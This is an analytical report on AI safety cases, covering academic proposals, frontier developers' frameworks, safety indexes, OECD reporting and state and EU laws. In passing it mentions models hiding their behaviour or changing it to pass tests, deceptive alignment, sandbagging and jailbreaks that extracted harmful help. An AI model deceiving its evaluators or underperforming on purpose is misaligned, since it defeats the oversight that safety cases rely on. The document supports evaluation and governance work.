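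Habli and colleagues regard safety as a property of a system in a context, so they would not call a general-purpose model safe or unsafe in itself. In their approach, the model's developer shows, with high confidence, that it doesn't do things that would be worrying in any context, such as hiding its behaviour during tests. Whoever builds the model into a product then argues that the product is safe where people will use it. An overarching ethical argument addresses who benefits and who bears the risk.

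One of their examples is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can harm the patient. The original system recommended such a change in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for doctors treating the same patients. The researchers retrained it with a penalty for sudden changes, and the figure fell to 8 per cent.

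A safety case needs a known hazard, a design change aimed at it, and a measurement before and after, and this example has all three. It was possible because doctors could name the hazard and their own practice supplied a standard. Habli and colleagues' example for a general-purpose model is much less encouraging. In a government evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jailbreaks got the model to assist with harmful requests. Habli and colleagues correctly reply that technical safeguards are only one of several controls, but their division of labour works best where an institution such as a hospital or an airline can write the second argument, and somebody using a chatbot at home has no such institution.

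The hardest objection to answer is that even developers don't understand well how their models work. Buhl and colleagues concede this, and also that test results will become weaker evidence if models change their behaviour to pass. They reply that a developer who can't write an adequate case for a dangerous system shouldn't release it. On this view, the difficulty of writing a case comes from the system, and the method is useful because it exposes that difficulty.

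That is a good reply where a reviewer can reject the case. A company that judges its own case will be tempted to lower the standard for "adequate" instead. Buhl and colleagues advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases for AI until the methods are more robust. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence from other industries that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

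### Whether the comparison with industry holds

Feakins and colleagues examine the reason AI researchers usually give for adopting safety cases, which is that safety-critical industries already use them. This is a good reason only if the techniques that make safety cases useful in those industries carry over to AI. Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have largely borrowed the name without the techniques, in which case the record of other industries does not support using safety cases for AI.

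Their main complaint is that the safety cases in the AI papers mostly start with a finished model and rest on whether anyone can find something wrong with it. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. The criticism fits Clymer et al. and Goemans et al., who say they focus on the decision to deploy. It is less fair to Buhl et al., who tell developers to sketch the safety case while still planning the training run.

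Feakins and colleagues also respond to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His worry resembles Leveson's. They answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, though the Nimrod safety case was not used that way.

Their own worked example is an argument in Kelly's notation about two hazards. One is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard they list controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, starting with steps such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. This is closer to industrial practice than the cyber template. But the diagram has "X%" where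 the results should go, so it too is an outline still to be filled in. Habli co-wrote this paper and *The BIG Argument*, so the York group is both a source for the Second Key Update and a critic of its other sources.

Another paper from 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, classifies the claims and arguments that a safety case might contain. One category is the comparative argument, in which a developer infers that a system is safe because it is no worse than some baseline. Such a classification can help developers choose a form of argument, but not judge whether the argument is sound. To judge that, researchers would have to compare the claims in a complete case written before a model's release with what happened afterwards. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a leading model.

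## Evidence on how AI developers use safety cases

The Second Key Update states that several leading developers "now reference safety cases" in their frameworks. It cites three company documents for this: version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the report that Anthropic published in 2025 with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

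The Google document directly supports the statement, but the two Anthropic references are weaker support. One is version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework, from 2023. Anthropic had reached version 2.2 by the time of the update, so version 1.0 can't show what the framework contained in late 2025. The other is a report on one model rather than a framework.

### What the frameworks promise

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines "Critical Capability Levels", each the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route, such as helping somebody carry out a cyberattack. When a model reaches a misuse level, Google's staff develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, which must show that the severe risks "have been reduced to an appropriate level". The case is reviewed before release. In a post about the previous version of the framework, Google DeepMind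 (2025) explained that a corporate governance body reviews the case, that general release goes ahead only if this body approves, and that staff keep updating the case afterwards.

On paper, this is a safety case in the engineering sense, including a reviewer with the power to refuse approval. The main difference from safety cases in other industries is that the reviewer is part of the company.

Google requires a safety case only when tests indicate that a model has reached a critical level. Otherwise, it deems the model's severe risks acceptable because the model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute much to them. This is an inability argument, and Google accepts it without a safety case. This saves effort, but if the tests miss that a model has reached a critical level, there will be no safety case in which a reviewer could find the mistake. For misuse, the requirement also applies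 only to releases outside the company.

Google also allows the safety case to take account of other companies' models. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its own release is less likely to add much risk. This reasoning has some merit, since a criminal who can already use the rival's model gains little from a second one. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. In aviation, a manufacturer could hardly justify a faulty fuel pipe on the grounds that a competitor's aircraft has the same fault.

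In April 2026, Google revised the procedure and gave safety cases a smaller role. Under the 2025 version, the assessment of safeguards took the form of a safety case. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff assess the residual risk, and a "supplemental safety case" informs that assessment for models at a critical level. Google now also assesses the residual risk of models at the new, lower "Tracked Capability Levels", but doesn't require a safety case for them. The rules for accepting a risk are slightly stricter, because the 2025 text introduced the conditions with "for example" and the 2026 text drops those words.

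Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks better fit the update's looser phrase, "or equivalent analysis". METR, a research group that tests AI models, quotes both in its 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses a capability threshold needs safeguards "intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels". OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Each company would need to defend its claim and could do so in a written analysis, but neither passage specifies an argument of the kind Kelly describes.

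METR compared twelve company frameworks and listed nine common elements. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, nine have capability thresholds, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. The nine elements do not include a reasoned argument that the model is safe, so this evidence would not support a claim much broader than the update's "several leading developers".

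The frameworks are also vague about the claim that a safety case would have to support. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The failure to define risk tolerance is the more serious weakness for a safety case, because a reviewer can't reject a claim of "acceptable" risk if the company hasn't decided what would be unacceptable.

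In its assessment *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. It also asks Anthropic to reverse what it calls a "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It asks OpenAI to adopt thresholds that outsiders can enforce and to end the leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. A safety case regime depends on the reviewer having a veto, and an internal reviewer whom executives can overrule does not have one.

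### A published report compared with a safety case

Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 shows how close a developer's documents can come to a safety case. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* describes the report's contents and rates it as highly detailed.

Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations on biological and other weapons of mass destruction, with human and AI results for comparison. One measured how much the model helped people work out how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic also published about 30 pages on whether the model deceives its users, pursues hidden goals or underperforms on purpose. To test for cyberattack capabilities, the company gave the model 58 of its own capture-the-flag exercises, 39 from a public benchmark, and three simulated networks to attack.

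The cyber results don't support any definite claim. Future of Life Institute staff note that Anthropic's policy tracked cyber abilities without setting a formal threshold for them. Readers who know how many exercises the model solved therefore still can't tell what score would have been too high. The biological results are more useful because the policy did set thresholds for biological weapons. Even so, capability tests mainly help decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, not whether those safeguards work.

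The argument is the weakest part. An expert who graded the companies for the Index complained that the reasoning linking a test to a risk "is usually absent", and the institute advised Anthropic to add such reasoning to its model reports. Kelly made much the same complaint about industrial safety cases. Anthropic could fix this without new experiments by writing down, for each test, which claim the result supports and what result would have counted against it.

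Deloitte, a consultancy, took part in the biological testing of Claude Opus 4, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, ran its own tests. This outside testing is a strength of the report, but it is not a review of the whole safety case. The Index's reviewers found that none of the seven companies they graded had commissioned an independent check of its internal safety evaluations. They also thought the outside tests gave limited assurance because the testers had to sign non-disclosure agreements. The report offers much of the evidence for a safety case, but only part of the argument and no independent review of the whole.

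### The AI Safety Index and "Audit Cards"

The Summer 2025 Index is one of two studies the update cites as grounds for doubt about company documentation. Between March and June 2025, Future of Life Institute staff collected public documents on seven companies and sent each a 34-question survey. Only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI replied. Six outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas, using 33 indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Not every expert graded every area, and each could decide how much weight to give an indicator.

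| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | C | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C− | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | D+ |
| Meta | D | D | D+ |
| Zhipu AI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |

Google DeepMind had already promised safety cases by then, but its framework got a lower grade than Anthropic's and OpenAI's and the same grade as Meta's and xAI's. The reviewers evidently gave the promise little weight. They mainly criticized the frameworks for covering too few risks and lacking external oversight, which a safety case does not provide if the company reviews it itself.

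In the update, Bengio cites the Index for the claim that leading firms often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documentation. The closest result in the Index is only that none of the seven companies had a concrete, public process for notifying governments about critical incidents. A company without such a process could still compare every incident with its safety documentation, so the Index is weak evidence for the claim, though the claim may well be true.

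Bengio cites the other study, *Audit Cards* by Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), for the finding that evaluation reports leave out details and so are hard to interpret. The Index's reviewers similarly found that companies seldom explained why they had chosen a test or how to interpret the result.

These sources are not fully independent of the update. Jessica Newman, a Berkeley researcher, graded companies for the Index and was in the update's writing group. Stuart Russell, another grader, was a senior adviser to the update, and Bengio had sat on the panel for the previous edition of the Index. Stephen Casper co-wrote both *Audit Cards* and the update. The update therefore adds little independent confirmation of the findings, though such overlap is common in a small field and doesn't make them wrong.

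Later editions report little improvement on the points that matter most for safety cases. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from very advanced AI. Company leaders had spoken more openly about such risks, but the institute found that this had not led to quantitative safety plans.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that all these grades are limited, because its staff can't verify what companies report and find it hard to distinguish a company that does poor work from one that keeps its work private. A grader who relies on public documents would give the same mark to a developer that wrote an excellent safety case but kept it private and to one that wrote none. The grades are therefore better evidence about what an outsider can check than about how safe a company is. Keeping a safety case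 private is only a partial excuse for a low grade, though, because much of the method's value comes from letting somebody else check the reasoning.

### The OECD analysis of 20 organisations

The update's evidence that companies use safety cases inconsistently includes an OECD analysis of reports submitted under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to volunteer answers to 39 questions about how they manage risk, which the OECD publishes. The analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025), presents "preliminary insights" from 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also telecommunications companies and advisory, research and educational institutions.

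Bengio reports that most of the 20 combined measurements with expert judgement. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes. The lack of checking matters more for safety cases. If a company claims that its filter stops dangerous requests, the best test is what the filter lets through in use. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the same analysis more positively, and its ten main findings include neither this problem nor safety cases.

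The OECD's method of collecting the answers limits what they can show. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed some of them. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Most were general, rarely gave figures such as error rates, and didn't clearly separate what an organisation already did from what it planned to do.

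The responses lack detail partly because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, many questions asked whether an organisation did something but not how. An organisation might check its controls every week and never mention it. However, a company with good results has a reason to publish them, so the general lack of such reports is at least weak evidence that few companies have good results. The sample is also a poor guide to how often developers of leading models use safety cases, because it includes consultancies that only advise clients on AI and have no model to write a safety case about.

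The OECD launched a revised reporting framework in June 2026. It asked organisations to report by 1 September to be included in its next analysis (OECD, 2026).

### What the law requires

Of the main laws and codes, the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to requiring a safety case. Developers can voluntarily sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The part that METR quotes requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that justifies why they consider its risks acceptable and describes the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

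The code still differs from the practice the January Report describes in other industries, where the regulator sets the limit. Under the code, the developer defines the tiers and doesn't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. The EU can demand information and, under the AI Act, restrict or withdraw a model. Developers therefore face a heavier burden of proof than under a purely voluntary framework, but a gap in the evidence doesn't automatically keep a model off the market.

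California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its central requirement, quoted by METR, is that a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. The developer chooses those thresholds. The law makes it harder for a company to abandon its own policy quietly, but doesn't require the company to prove to anyone that a particular model is safe.

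New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Prompt reports could help connect incidents to documentation if somebody compares each incident with what the company had claimed.

The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Whether these audits serve the same purpose as a safety case review will depend on what the auditors examine. They could confirm that a company followed every step of its framework without asking whether the framework's limits were strict enough. The railway inspector whom Haddon-Cave quoted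 had seen auditors do much the same with safety cases.
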